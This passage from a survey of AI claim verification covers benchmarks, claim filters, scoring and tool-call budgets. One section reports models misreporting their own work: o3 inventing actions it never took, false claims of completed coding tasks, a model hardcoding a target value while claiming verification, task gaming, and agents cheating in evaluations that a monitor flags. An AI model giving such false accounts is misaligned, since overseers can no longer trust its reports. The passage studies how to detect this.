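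*A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) uses a looser rule. Its judge must not let an uncheckable side clause override a main claim that the table supports, so "the plant generated 3.2 million megawatt-hours in 2023 because maintenance had improved" could pass on the output figure alone. The instructions also conflict, because they require "not enough information" whenever the table lacks the relevant data, but "refuted" when the main part of a compound claim is unsupported. Splitting the sentence into separate claims before checking them avoids both problems.

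Splitting a sentence into separate facts can also lose the link between them. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation, but both could be true even if the victory didn't strengthen his reputation. A verifier that checks only those two facts accepts the causal claim without checking it.

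The usual way to make a prediction checkable is to reword it to name who made it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts "X predicts Y" as a checkable fact about what X said, even if Y is speculative, and drops speculation that has no named source. This is sensible, but a "supported" label then means only that X made the prediction, and readers may take it as support for the prediction itself.

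A hard rule can sometimes refute a prediction that no tool could confirm. The plant can produce at most about 3.5 million megawatt-hours a year, so a verifier can already reject a forecast of 4.2 million for 2027, as long as there are no plans to enlarge the plant.

Claims of non-existence are also easier to refute than to confirm. One report of a fatal accident refutes the claim in the table, but an empty search only makes the claim more likely. Suppose the verifier starts with even odds that an accident has happened, and its search would find a report 70% of the time if there had been one. After an empty search, the probability that there was no accident is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%. Searching a complete register of accidents would give a much firmer answer.

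Claims about every record in a collection cause the same difficulty. *Evergreen* (2026) notes that confirming "all reviews are positive" may require reading every review, and each of its data sets has over 1,000 reviews. "No review mentions a refund" is also a claim about every review.

### Claims that a database cannot decide

*ClaimDB*, a benchmark by the makers of Thucy and two colleagues, tests whether models can tell when a database has no answer. It contains 53,368 claims about 80 real databases. On average, the database behind a claim has 11 tables and 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens (the word fragments that models read). That is far too much for a model to read at once, so it has to write queries.

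The researchers started from questions that people had already paired with SQL queries. They kept and ran the queries that combine many records, for example by averaging or ranking them. GPT-5 then used each question and its answer to write claims that were true, false or impossible to decide from the database. Three models from other companies reviewed the claims, and the researchers discarded the roughly 14% that at least one model flagged.

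The undecidable claims are of three types. These examples come from a database of California schools:

- **Out-of-schema (12,644 claims):** most families in Hyampom choose homeschooling. The database has no data on homeschooling.
- **Counterfactual (5,786):** if Pinecrest had opened a new campus in 2020, it would no longer be among the five cities with the lowest enrolment.
- **Subjective (5,554):** Emigrant Gap provides the most nurturing learning environment of four named cities.

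Another source, such as a local survey, might settle the homeschooling claim. More data about schools would not settle what counts as nurturing, and could at most support an estimate of the effect a new campus would have had. "Not enough information" therefore covers claims that need a different source as well as claims that no lookup can settle. A verifier should label the two kinds separately, because another search could help only with the first.

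The main test has about 1,000 claims, a third of them true, a third false and a third undecidable. The researchers made the test harder by choosing out-of-schema and counterfactual claims close to the subject of the database. For a database of Chicago crimes, for example, they would choose a claim that crimes in one district disproportionately involve tourists over a claim that the district's commander has a law degree.

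Thirty models could each run SQL queries before judging a claim. The best, gpt-5-mini, was right on 82.7% of the claims, while 17 models scored below 55%. Without the database, gpt-5-mini scored 36.7%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, so nearly all of its advantage over guessing came from the queries.

The *ClaimDB* paper, which appeared at a language-research conference in July 2026, tested only small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and open models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. The best models of late 2026 could therefore score higher than 82.7%.

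### Abstaining too little and too much

The *ClaimDB* scores hide opposite mistakes. This table gives the share of each kind of claim that a model labelled correctly, in percent.

| Model | True claims | False claims | Undecidable claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 75.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| gpt-oss:20b (open) | 66.9 | 68.8 | 86.2 | 74.0 |
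| qwen3:8b (open) | 30.6 | 31.1 | 94.0 | 52.1 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 57.7 | 65.6 | 10.7 | 44.5 |
| qwen3:1.7b (open) | 6.0 | 4.8 | 98.2 | 36.6 |

The two strongest models seldom abstained when the database held the answer, but they gave a decisive verdict on 22% and 32% of the undecidable claims. Many open models instead abstained too often. Qwen3:8b recognised 94% of the undecidable claims, but only because it abstained on most of the others too. The split between open and closed models has exceptions, since the open gpt-oss:20b is fairly balanced and OpenAI's closed gpt-4.1-nano abstained far too often.

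When a model abstains too rarely, its refutations become less reliable. Of the claims that gpt-5-mini marked as false, 29% were actually true or undecidable. Its acceptances were more reliable, with 12.5% wrong.

A verifier therefore needs to judge how likely its verdict is to be right, and its users need to decide how likely is enough. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and an abstention scores 0. If the verdict is right with probability *p*, giving it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive only when

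*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

The verifier should answer whenever its confidence is above 50% if a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, but only above 80% if the harm is four times as large as the good.

This rule works only if the verifier's confidence is accurate, and a threshold that suits one set of questions can fail on another. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tests a data-analysis agent on 400 questions about two artificial company databases. About half the questions have no correct SQL query, so the agent should ask for clarification, abstain or refuse. A policy for choosing among these responses improved results on the validation questions but worsened them on the final test, because the agent abstained too often. A confidence model fitted to data also did worse than the hand-weighted formula it replaced.

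Larger models face the same trade-off when they answer from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error.

### Removing uncheckable claims before the search

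Many verifiers try to discard uncheckable claims before they search. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details that identify it, such as time and place. It leaves out advice, fiction and opinions. It found 0.03 checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's short stories, compared with 2.31 in GPT-4's continuations of passages from non-fiction books. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, is also limited to checkable claims.

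Claimify, a system by Metropolitansky and Larson, works in three steps:

1. A language model decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable. If only part of it does, the model rewrites the sentence to keep that part.
2. The model looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", it has to work out from the context who "they" are, which policy and which year. If readers would be unlikely to agree on an answer, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.
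3. The model splits what remains into atomic claims.

The second step can discard checkable facts, but it prevents the verifier from checking a claim that the writer may not have made.

To compare filters, three people labelled 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. In the final sample, 63% of sentences contained a factual claim. The table converts the published error rates into mistakes per 1,000 such sentences.

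| Method | Sentences with a factual claim that it skipped | Sentences without one that it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 38 | 43 |
| VeriScore | 203 | 8 |
| SAFE's claim extraction | 3 | 346 |

SAFE's extraction step removes almost no sentences, so without its later relevance check it would run searches on hundreds of sentences that contain no facts to check. VeriScore wastes very few searches but skips about a third of the sentences that contain facts, so it misses any errors in them. Claimify best balances wasted searches against missed facts in this comparison, although one of its authors was among the three people who labelled the sentences. All three methods ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might narrow the differences.

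A filter can also keep a sentence but lose the details that need checking. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good filter keeps the two numbers and drops "iconic". If a filter extracts "the flag has numerous stars and stripes", the claim is still factual, but checking it won't reveal a wrong number. When Metropolitansky and Larson scored the separate pieces of information in each sentence, VeriScore captured 56.1% of the checkable pieces and Claimify 87.6%.

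### How filtering changes a factuality score

The usual factuality score begins with precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims. Suppose an answer contains six supported facts, one unsupported fact and three opinions. If the verifier extracts everything and finds no support for the opinions, precision is 6/10, or 60%. If it drops the opinions first, precision is 6/7, or 86%. Scores from verifiers with different filters are not comparable, because the same answer can get a different score from each.

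Precision alone would reward a model for writing one safe fact and nothing else. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine it with recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, up to a maximum of 1. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models make on similar questions. If *K* is 8, the example answer has a recall of 6/8, or 75%. The combined score is the F1 of the two:

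- with the opinions: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67
- without them: 2 × 0.857 × 0.75 / (0.857 + 0.75) ≈ 0.80

The recall term favours long answers, even to questions that need only a short one. Researchers also set the target, *K*, in different ways. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, sets *K* to the median number of supported claims instead of all extracted claims. This usually lowers the target and so raises the score.

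Dropping inconclusive claims after the search changes the supported share much more than dropping opinions before it. In Song and colleagues' study of search results, 55% of all claims were supported, but the share rises to 95% if the inconclusive ones are left out. The higher figure would be a misleading measure of accuracy, because the inconclusive claims had already passed the filter as checkable and some may be inventions that no web page mentions. A fair report would give the numbers of supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims.

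### Claims about the model's own work

AI agents also make claims about what they have done, such as "I ran the tests and they passed". No public database records this, but the software that carries out the agent's commands can. The sentence contains several claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests | The command in the execution log |
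| The tests passed | The output that the test program returned |
| They tested the final code | No later change to the code in the log |
| They were the intended tests | A comparison of the test files before and after the work |

The log is reliable only if the agent cannot write to it. Otherwise the agent could add a line that reports a pass, and the verifier would be checking the model's claim against more of the model's own text. The surrounding software should record each command and its output, and store them where the agent has no permission to change them.

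*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, showed why such logs matter. OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, and defended the claims when users questioned them. In one conversation it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer, though it had no such computer.

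Developers now test for this behaviour. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes an Anthropic test for models that claim to have tools they were not given, or that invent the content of missing files. Digital Applied (2026) reports a more direct measurement from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, in which 4.6% of the model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rates in ordinary use may differ from those in tests. The September system card for Mythos 5.1 says that this model is less likely than previous ones to falsely claim to have completed a task.

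A log must also include the code that ran. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. The script had assigned the known target value rather than getting it from the integral it was supposed to evaluate. A log with only "script finished" and the right number would have appeared to confirm the claim.

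The database agent in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) must cite a completed query or a saved description of the database for every claim in its report. The server rejects any citation that does not match the run's records, though this rule also blocks some useful work. A valid citation of a query proves that the query ran, but the agent may still have misread the result.

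*No Trace, No Claim* (2026) tests a system that gives an answer only when its execution record supports it. On 282 questions about networks that change over time, the system answered 199 and got 54.8% of those right. A system that wrote SQL without this check answered 266 and got 30.1% of those right. The researchers designed the questions around the operations available to their own system, so the check may explain only part of the gap. Even with the check, almost half the answers were wrong. A record can show that an answer follows from the steps the system took, but the system may have chosen the wrong steps.

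Long logs are also a problem because someone has to read them. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a language model to read agents' full records and mark where they cheated in evaluations. The institute tested this monitor on known cases and treats its counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cheating. A fixed program is more dependable for a narrow question, such as whether the test command ran after the last change to the code.

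### Claims about the model's reasons

Suppose the agent adds, "I skipped the slow tests because I thought they were irrelevant." The log can show that it skipped them, but not why. The log may contain the reasoning the model wrote before acting, but that text is also the model's output and may leave out what influenced the decision. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which makes that text weaker evidence.

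A model can make the same false report for different reasons. *Why do models task game* examines models that make unfinished tasks look finished, for example by falsely claiming completion. This behaviour could come from a crude habit learned in training or from a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted. AI Digest ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each in a shared online project and found many self-serving falsehoods. It found no case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so, and it declined to call the falsehoods lies.

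Researchers can test some claims about why a model did something by running it again with one thing changed, which they cannot do with a power plant's past year. *Sample binary causal claims* lists 20 claims about what caused a model's behaviour. In one case, a model wrote `related_reviews` in its code although the program it was working with used the name `relatedReviews`. To test a proposed cause, the researchers changed it and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common. They labelled the claim true only if the rate changed.

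This method shows what affects a model's behaviour over many runs. It cannot establish which influence decided a particular run, or whether the model meant to deceive anyone. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. A confession such as "I did not run the last test" can help a verifier find the relevant part of the log. If the model also confesses a motive, the verifier labels that claim "not enough information" until an experiment tests it.

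## How should a limited number of tool calls be spent?

A verifier often can't afford to check every claim thoroughly, even after setting aside those that no tool can settle. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, so checking a long research report with 300 claims would cost about $350. A verifier with less to spend has to choose which claims to check, which method to try first, when to pay for a more reliable check, and when to stop.

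### Budgets and actual use

Tool calls themselves often account for a small part of the total cost. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, priced each web search and each page opened at a tenth of a cent. In one of their tests, a basic search agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 16 calls per question, which cost 1.6 cents out of a total of 9.9. The rest paid for the text the model read and wrote, which grows with every search result.

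Calls also take time, especially when each one depends on the result of the last. SAFE took 28 minutes per answer when its steps ran one after another. Long results use up context, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. To save space, Liu and colleagues cut off each web page at 150,000 characters and showed the model only the latest tool result. Many search services and databases also limit how many requests a customer can send per minute.

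A tool-call budget is a ceiling, and the verifier may stay far below it. The agent that made 16 calls per question had permission to make 200: 100 searches and 100 page visits. If a verifier may call tool *i* at most *b*ᵢ times, calls it *c*ᵢ times and pays *P*ᵢ per call, then the check costs

text cost + *c*₁*P*₁ + *c*₂*P*₂ + …, with each *c*ᵢ no larger than *b*ᵢ.

The cost depends on *c*, so it can differ widely between two verifiers with the same budget. A fair comparison reports both the number of calls each verifier made and the number it could have made.

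A tool-call budget can be set per claim or shared across claims. A limit of three calls per claim allows 30 calls for ten claims, but a verifier can't move unused calls from an easy claim to a hard one. A shared budget of 30 calls allows this, but one hard claim may use up most of them.

### Which claims to check

A verifier should spend its calls where they are likely to prevent the most harm. The expected harm prevented per call is

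chance of error × harm × chance of detection ÷ calls needed.

The chance of error is the probability that the claim is wrong. The harm is what follows if a wrong claim stands, in whatever unit suits the user. The chance of detection is the probability that the check would catch the error. Here are three invented claims:

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm | Chance of detection | Calls | Harm prevented | Per call |
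|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

With three calls available, the verifier should check claims A and B. Checking both prevents an expected harm of 0.67. A verifier that ranked claims only by how likely they were to be wrong would start with C, but checking C takes four calls and would still miss the error 40% of the time.

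The ranking can fail when the budget is very small. With two calls, the verifier would check A first and have one call left, too few for B. Checking only B would prevent more harm (0.40 against 0.27). When there are few claims, the verifier can avoid this mistake by comparing every combination that fits the budget.

Some checks need no call to an outside service. Once the verifier knows a power plant's capacity, applying the rule about maximum output takes one multiplication, so the verifier should do that before searching for the actual output. One call can also check several claims. If the operator's annual report gives the output for both 2023 and 2024, the verifier should add up the benefit of checking both figures before dividing by one call. The verifier has almost no chance of detecting an error in a claim about why output rose, so that claim scores near zero however doubtful it is.

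The chance of error is the hardest number to estimate. EAVer relies on the model's own confidence, but models are often confident in their mistakes, and EAVer skips those. A verifier can guard against this by also checking a few confident claims at random. The chance of detection is easier to estimate, because developers can run the check on claims they already know to be wrong.

The formula also leaves out false rejects, the right claims that a check removes. When a model is rarely wrong, these can outnumber the errors caught. A check that removes 18 wrong claims and 49 right ones is worthwhile only if keeping a wrong claim does roughly three times as much harm as losing a right one, or if a person reviews each rejection before anything is deleted.

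### Which method to try first

CEDAR, the system that turns claims into database queries, can choose between cheap single attempts and expensive agents. Jayasekara and Trummer treat the order as an optimisation problem. CEDAR always pays for the first method. It pays for the second only if the first fails, and for the third only if the first two fail. If method *i* costs *c*ᵢ and succeeds with probability *a*ᵢ, the expected cost is

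*c*₁ + (1 − *a*₁)*c*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)*c*₃ + …

The whole sequence fails only if every method fails, so it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₃)…

Suppose a cheap method costs 1 cent and succeeds 60% of the time, and a strong one costs 10 cents and succeeds 80% of the time:

- Cheap method first: 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 cents
- Strong method first: 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 10.2 cents

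Either order succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92%, so starting with the cheap method halves the cost and loses nothing.

Comparing the expected costs of the two orders shows that the method with the lower ratio of cost to success probability should go first, even if it costs more. In the original example, the ratios are 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 for the cheap method and 10/0.8 = 12.5 for the expensive one, so the cheap method goes first. If the cheap method succeeded only 5% of the time, its ratio would rise to 20, and starting with it would cost 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 cents on average, compared with 10.2 cents for the reverse order.

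The 5 cents is an average. A claim costs 1 cent if the cheap method settles it and 11 cents if it doesn't. Checking a thousand claims would cost about $50, but a strict limit of 10 cents per claim would rule out the second step.

These formulas assume that different methods, and retries of the same method, fail independently. Suppose instead that the strong method can handle every claim the cheap one can, plus another 20% of all claims. The second step then succeeds on only half of the claims that the first step failed on, and the sequence succeeds 80% of the time instead of 92%. The cost is still 5 cents, because it depends only on how often the first method fails.

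A model that misreads a column name once will probably misread it again when it retries, but the formulas treat each attempt as independent. According to them, up to three attempts with the cheap method would cost an average of 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 cents and succeed 93.6% of the time, which makes the strong method seem unnecessary. If every retry repeated the first failure, the success rate would stay at 60%.

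Jayasekara and Trummer acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification and partly correct for it. CEDAR adds some randomness to the model's output when it retries a method. Among the sequences that reach the user's accuracy target, it keeps those with the largest number of different methods, then picks the cheapest. CEDAR takes an accuracy target rather than a budget, but the same formulas can find the most accurate sequence within a given budget.

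A wrong query whose result happens to be close to the claimed value also stops the sequence before the stronger method runs.

Developers need labelled examples to estimate each method's cost and success rate. To test how well the estimates transfer, the researchers tuned sequences on single documents and applied them to claims from other kinds of sources, such as newspapers and developer surveys. In 80% of cases, the cost less than doubled and the F1 score fell by less than 0.1. New models change prices and success rates, so developers must update the estimates regularly.

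### When to pay for a stronger check

CEDAR uses the claimed value to detect when a cheap method may have failed. Many other checks give only a score, such as a small model's estimate that an answer is right. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) studied when such a score is good enough. They call the score weak verification. Strong verification is an expensive check whose verdict the system treats as final, such as an expert's careful reading.

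Suppose the score *W* is accurate in the sense that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Let the strong check cost 1, a false accept cost 10 and a false reject cost 5. The system then has three options for each answer:

- Accepting it costs 10(1 − *W*) on average.
- Rejecting it costs 5*W* on average.
- Calling the strong check costs 1.

Accepting is the best option when *W* is above 0.9, and rejecting is best when *W* is below 0.2. Between those thresholds, the strong check is worth running.

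A cheap check saves money only if many of its scores are close to 0 or 1. If 70% of all answers are right, a check that scores every answer 0.7 is accurate on average but never identifies an answer that the system could safely accept or reject.

Nobody knows in advance how accurate the scores are, and their accuracy may change as new kinds of question arrive. The researchers' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, therefore adjusts the two thresholds as it runs. It accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends those in between to the strong check. It also sends the strong check a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject. Without this random share, it could not detect that the weaker check had begun to give high scores to wrong answers.

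Suppose the operator permits a false-accept rate of 15%. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the upper threshold by 0.85 of a step if the answer scored above it, and lowers the threshold by 0.15 of a step if the answer scored below it. These movements balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold. An answer that had a one-in-ten chance of being audited counts ten times, to represent similar answers that were not audited. The lower threshold moves in a similar way to control false rejects.

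Kiyani and colleagues prove that the false-accept rate stays below the chosen target plus a margin, whatever questions arrive and however bad the cheap check is. The margin shrinks as the system meets more wrong answers. If *N* is the number of wrong answers, *q* the smallest audit probability and 1 − δ the required confidence, the main term for random error is

√(2 ln(4/δ) / (*Nq*)).

With 95% confidence and an audit probability of 10%, this term is about 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000, so the guarantee is weak for a short job. In the experiments, the measured error rates settled near their 15% targets, much closer than the proof guarantees.

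The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems and on small Sudoku puzzles, where they checked each digit as the model proposed it.

| Method on Sudoku | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Selective, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Selective, 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Selective, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
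| Selective, 30% error targets | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the system used 46% fewer strong checks than when it ran them on everything, and it kept about nine tenths of the improvement over the weak check alone. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems because the weak check's scores were less decisive there. The system solved 60% of those problems with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when it checked everything.

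The guarantee also applies only to the average over all answers, so a system could meet a 15% target with 5% false accepts on easy questions and far more on hard ones. And it applies only to disagreements with the strong check, so the strong check's own mistakes remain. Even the specialists in the DeepFact study made many mistakes.

### Choosing between several cheap checks

A cheap check that works on easy questions may be overconfident on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to a pool of cheap checks. Its algorithm, OMVV, picks one check at random for each answer, with higher probabilities for checks that have been cheap and have agreed with the strong check. Each cheap check has its own thresholds. OMVV also combines the check's score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question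 that agree with this one.

The researchers prove a similar limit on errors. They also compare OMVV's loss with that of the best single check in the pool, and prove that the average gap shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. The loss combines cost and disagreement with the strong check.

In the tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question, and two small Qwen models served as weak checks. A call to the smaller one counted as 0.1 of a strong check, and a call to the larger one as 0.2. The permitted rate for both kinds of error was 20%.

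| Test and method | Questions solved | False accepts | False rejects | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, smaller Qwen only | 67.8% | 76.6% | 8.5% | 0.371 |
| MATH, larger Qwen only | 69.8% | 58.5% | 8.1% | 0.343 |
| MATH, OMVV | 73.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 0.308 |
| TriviaQA, smaller Qwen only | 80.3% | 40.3% | 4.1% | 0.293 |
| TriviaQA, larger Qwen only | 80.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 0.345 |
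| TriviaQA, OMVV | 83.3% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 0.278 |

OMVV was the most accurate and the cheapest on all four test sets. Of these, TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, is the closest to claim checking.

The single-check rows use Selective Strong Verification, yet their false-accept rates are far above the 20% target. Each of these two tests had 400 questions and so at most 2,000 answers, which may be too few for the thresholds to settle. The raw scores were also poor. On MATH, the Qwen models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83.

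Choosing between checks may not be the main reason for OMVV's lead. OMVV also used the agreement between answers, which helps when a lightweight check gives right and wrong answers nearly the same score. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the improvement to both features together, and their comparison does not separate the two effects.

OMVV's reported cost on MATH is also in doubt. The reported probability of choosing the smaller model was 0.551 for easy problems and 0.190 for hard ones, which implies a cost of at least 0.145 per answer for the cheap checks alone. Adding OMVV's 0.195 strong checks per answer brings the total to at least 0.340, which is above the reported 0.308 and just below the 0.343 for the larger Qwen model alone. Unless the figures come from different runs, the real saving on MATH may be close to zero, though the error rate would still be lower.

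### Why finding an answer takes more calls than checking a claim

A verifier that has chosen a claim and a method still has to decide when to stop making tool calls. Most research on stopping concerns question answering. To answer "Which power plant generated 3.2 million megawatt-hours in 2023?", an agent must search through thousands of possible answers. The claim "This plant generated 3.2 million megawatt-hours in 2023" already contains the plant, the year and the figure, so the verifier may need only one good record to check it. Results from question answering therefore probably overstate how many calls a simple claim needs.

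BrowseComp, a common test for search agents, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Liu and colleagues gave an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro different limits for each of its two tools, search and page reading. They then added Budget Tracker, which shows the agent how many calls it has used and has left after every tool result.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
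|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| Basic | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| Basic | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit from 10 to 100 improved accuracy by only 2.3 points, because the agent usually stopped long before the higher limit. It had either settled on an answer or run out of approaches to try. With Budget Tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as the basic agent with a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. It also opened nearly twice as many pages as the basic agent with the same limit, which suggests that it used its calls differently.

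Budget Tracker also starts with brief advice on how to use tools when much or little of the budget remains. The experiment does not separate the effect of this advice from that of the running count.

The same researchers built a fuller system, BATS, which plans its searches and checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. It keeps following a lead that looks promising even if some conditions remain unconfirmed. If it finds a contradiction or has too few calls left to pursue the lead, it switches to another. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, about twice the basic agent's score.

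BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 24.6% when it used the remaining calls on new attempts and then had a model choose among the answers. An agent's approval of its own answer is therefore a poor signal to stop, since models are poor judges of their own work.

These scores are all low by current standards. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a BrowseComp score of 84.4% for GPT-5.5. A newer model may stop at better moments without a reminder, so developers should retest Budget Tracker before relying on it.

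### Is there a plateau at three searches?

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, tested six models on three sets of questions with limits of one, two and three searches, and with no limit. They conclude that accuracy rises up to about three searches and then levels off. The table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

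| Question set | Second search | Third search | All further searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| HotpotQA | 15.2 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 7.5 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The second search raised accuracy most in every dataset, but accuracy levelled off after three searches only on HotpotQA. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, all six models improved further when the limit was removed. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.4%. Three searches is a reasonable starting limit for simple questions, but using it everywhere would reduce accuracy on harder ones.

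Better searches can help as much as additional ones. On HotpotQA, McCleary and Ghawaly combined keyword search with search by meaning, then used a small model to pick the five best passages from 100 candidates. This raised accuracy by 9.3 points on average over plain keyword search. If a verifier keeps finding irrelevant passages, it should change how it searches before raising its limit on tool calls.

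More searching does not help an agent that loses track of what it has found. Lee and colleagues wrote 300 difficult questions about Korean topics and allowed each model up to ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches on questions it got right and 9.2 on those it got wrong. In many failures, the agent had found relevant pages but stopped applying one of the question's conditions or settled on a candidate answer too early.

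Hard questions lead to both more searches and more errors, so these averages do not show that extra searches are useless. The researchers therefore doubled the limit to 20 for two models on a sample of 100 questions. Gemma-4-31B-it answered one fewer question correctly, and K-EXAONE-236B-A23B answered four more. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they rule out a large general benefit for these two models.

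### Stopping when the task is to check a claim

Claim checkers can decide after each search whether they need another. FIRE, a fact-checking system that Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model either give a verdict or write another query at each step. SAFE runs five searches by default, even when the first result settles the matter. Xie and colleagues reported that FIRE performed slightly better than earlier systems, with search costs 16.5 times lower and model costs 7.6 times lower on average. FIRE still relies on the model to recognise when it has enough evidence, so an overconfident model will stop too soon.

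Training can teach a model when a tool call is worthwhile. In *ToolSciVer*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check claims against the tables, charts and figures in scientific papers. The models can use tools to extract one row or column of a table, turn a chart into text, or enlarge part of a figure. During training, a model attempts each claim several times, and the reward for a correct verdict depends on the fewest calls used in any correct attempt.

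If that attempt needed no tools, a correct verdict keeps 90% of its reward with one call, 77% with two, and 50% with five, the maximum assumed in the formula. If every correct attempt used at least one call, an attempt that made none loses even the small reward for a properly formatted answer. The model therefore learns to avoid unnecessary calls but still make one when the claim requires it.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Correct on SciVer | Correct on MuSciClaims | Calls per claim |
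|---|---|---|---|
| Without the efficiency reward | 77.0% | 73.5% | 1.05 |
| With the efficiency reward | 81.2% | 78.6% | 0.74 |

The trained model made fewer calls and was more accurate. On SciVer, four of five untrained models did worse with tools than without them, and the fifth did no better. Apart from its price, a call can reduce accuracy, because a misread chart or an irrelevant table row can lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

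These claims take so few calls to check because the evidence is supplied with them. A verifier that has to find its evidence needs more calls. On ClaimDB, where models were allowed up to 20 calls to a large database, the best models averaged between 4 and 8. Claims from long research reports, like those in the DeepFact study, may also need follow-up queries.

### When more calls do help

Liu and colleagues also tested agents that repair software and agents that handle customer requests. The cost of each additional correct result is the extra cost divided by the number of extra correct results.

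| Change | Extra cost per task | Extra successes per 100 tasks | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search: limit from 10 to 100 per tool | 4.7 cents | 2.3 | $2.04 |
| Web search: Budget Tracker at a limit of 10 | 1.6 cents | 2.5 | $0.64 |
| Software repair: limit from 50 to 70 | 3.1 cents | 26.2 | $0.12 |
| Software repair: Budget Tracker at a limit of 50 | 0.4 cents | 18.6 | $0.02 |
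| Customer requests: limit from 10 to 30 | 0.25 cents | 11.2 | $0.02 |

The web-search figures are rough, because accuracy at a limit of 100 varied by about 1.2 points between runs. The contrast with software repair is still clear, since raising the repair agent's limit from 50 to 70 calls increased the share of repaired faults from 36.8% to 63.0%. With the limit of 50, the agent made 46 calls on average, so many attempts probably ended before the work was finished. Each call also let it inspect another file or run another test.

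A limit that agents never reach has no effect. Raising the limit for customer requests from 30 to 50 changed neither the success rate nor the number of calls. But reaching the limit does not prove that a higher one would help. On BrowseComp, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash used up a limit of 30 searches on 43% of the questions. With a limit of 100, it reached the limit on only 2.6%, yet its accuracy rose only from 9.0% to 10.0%.

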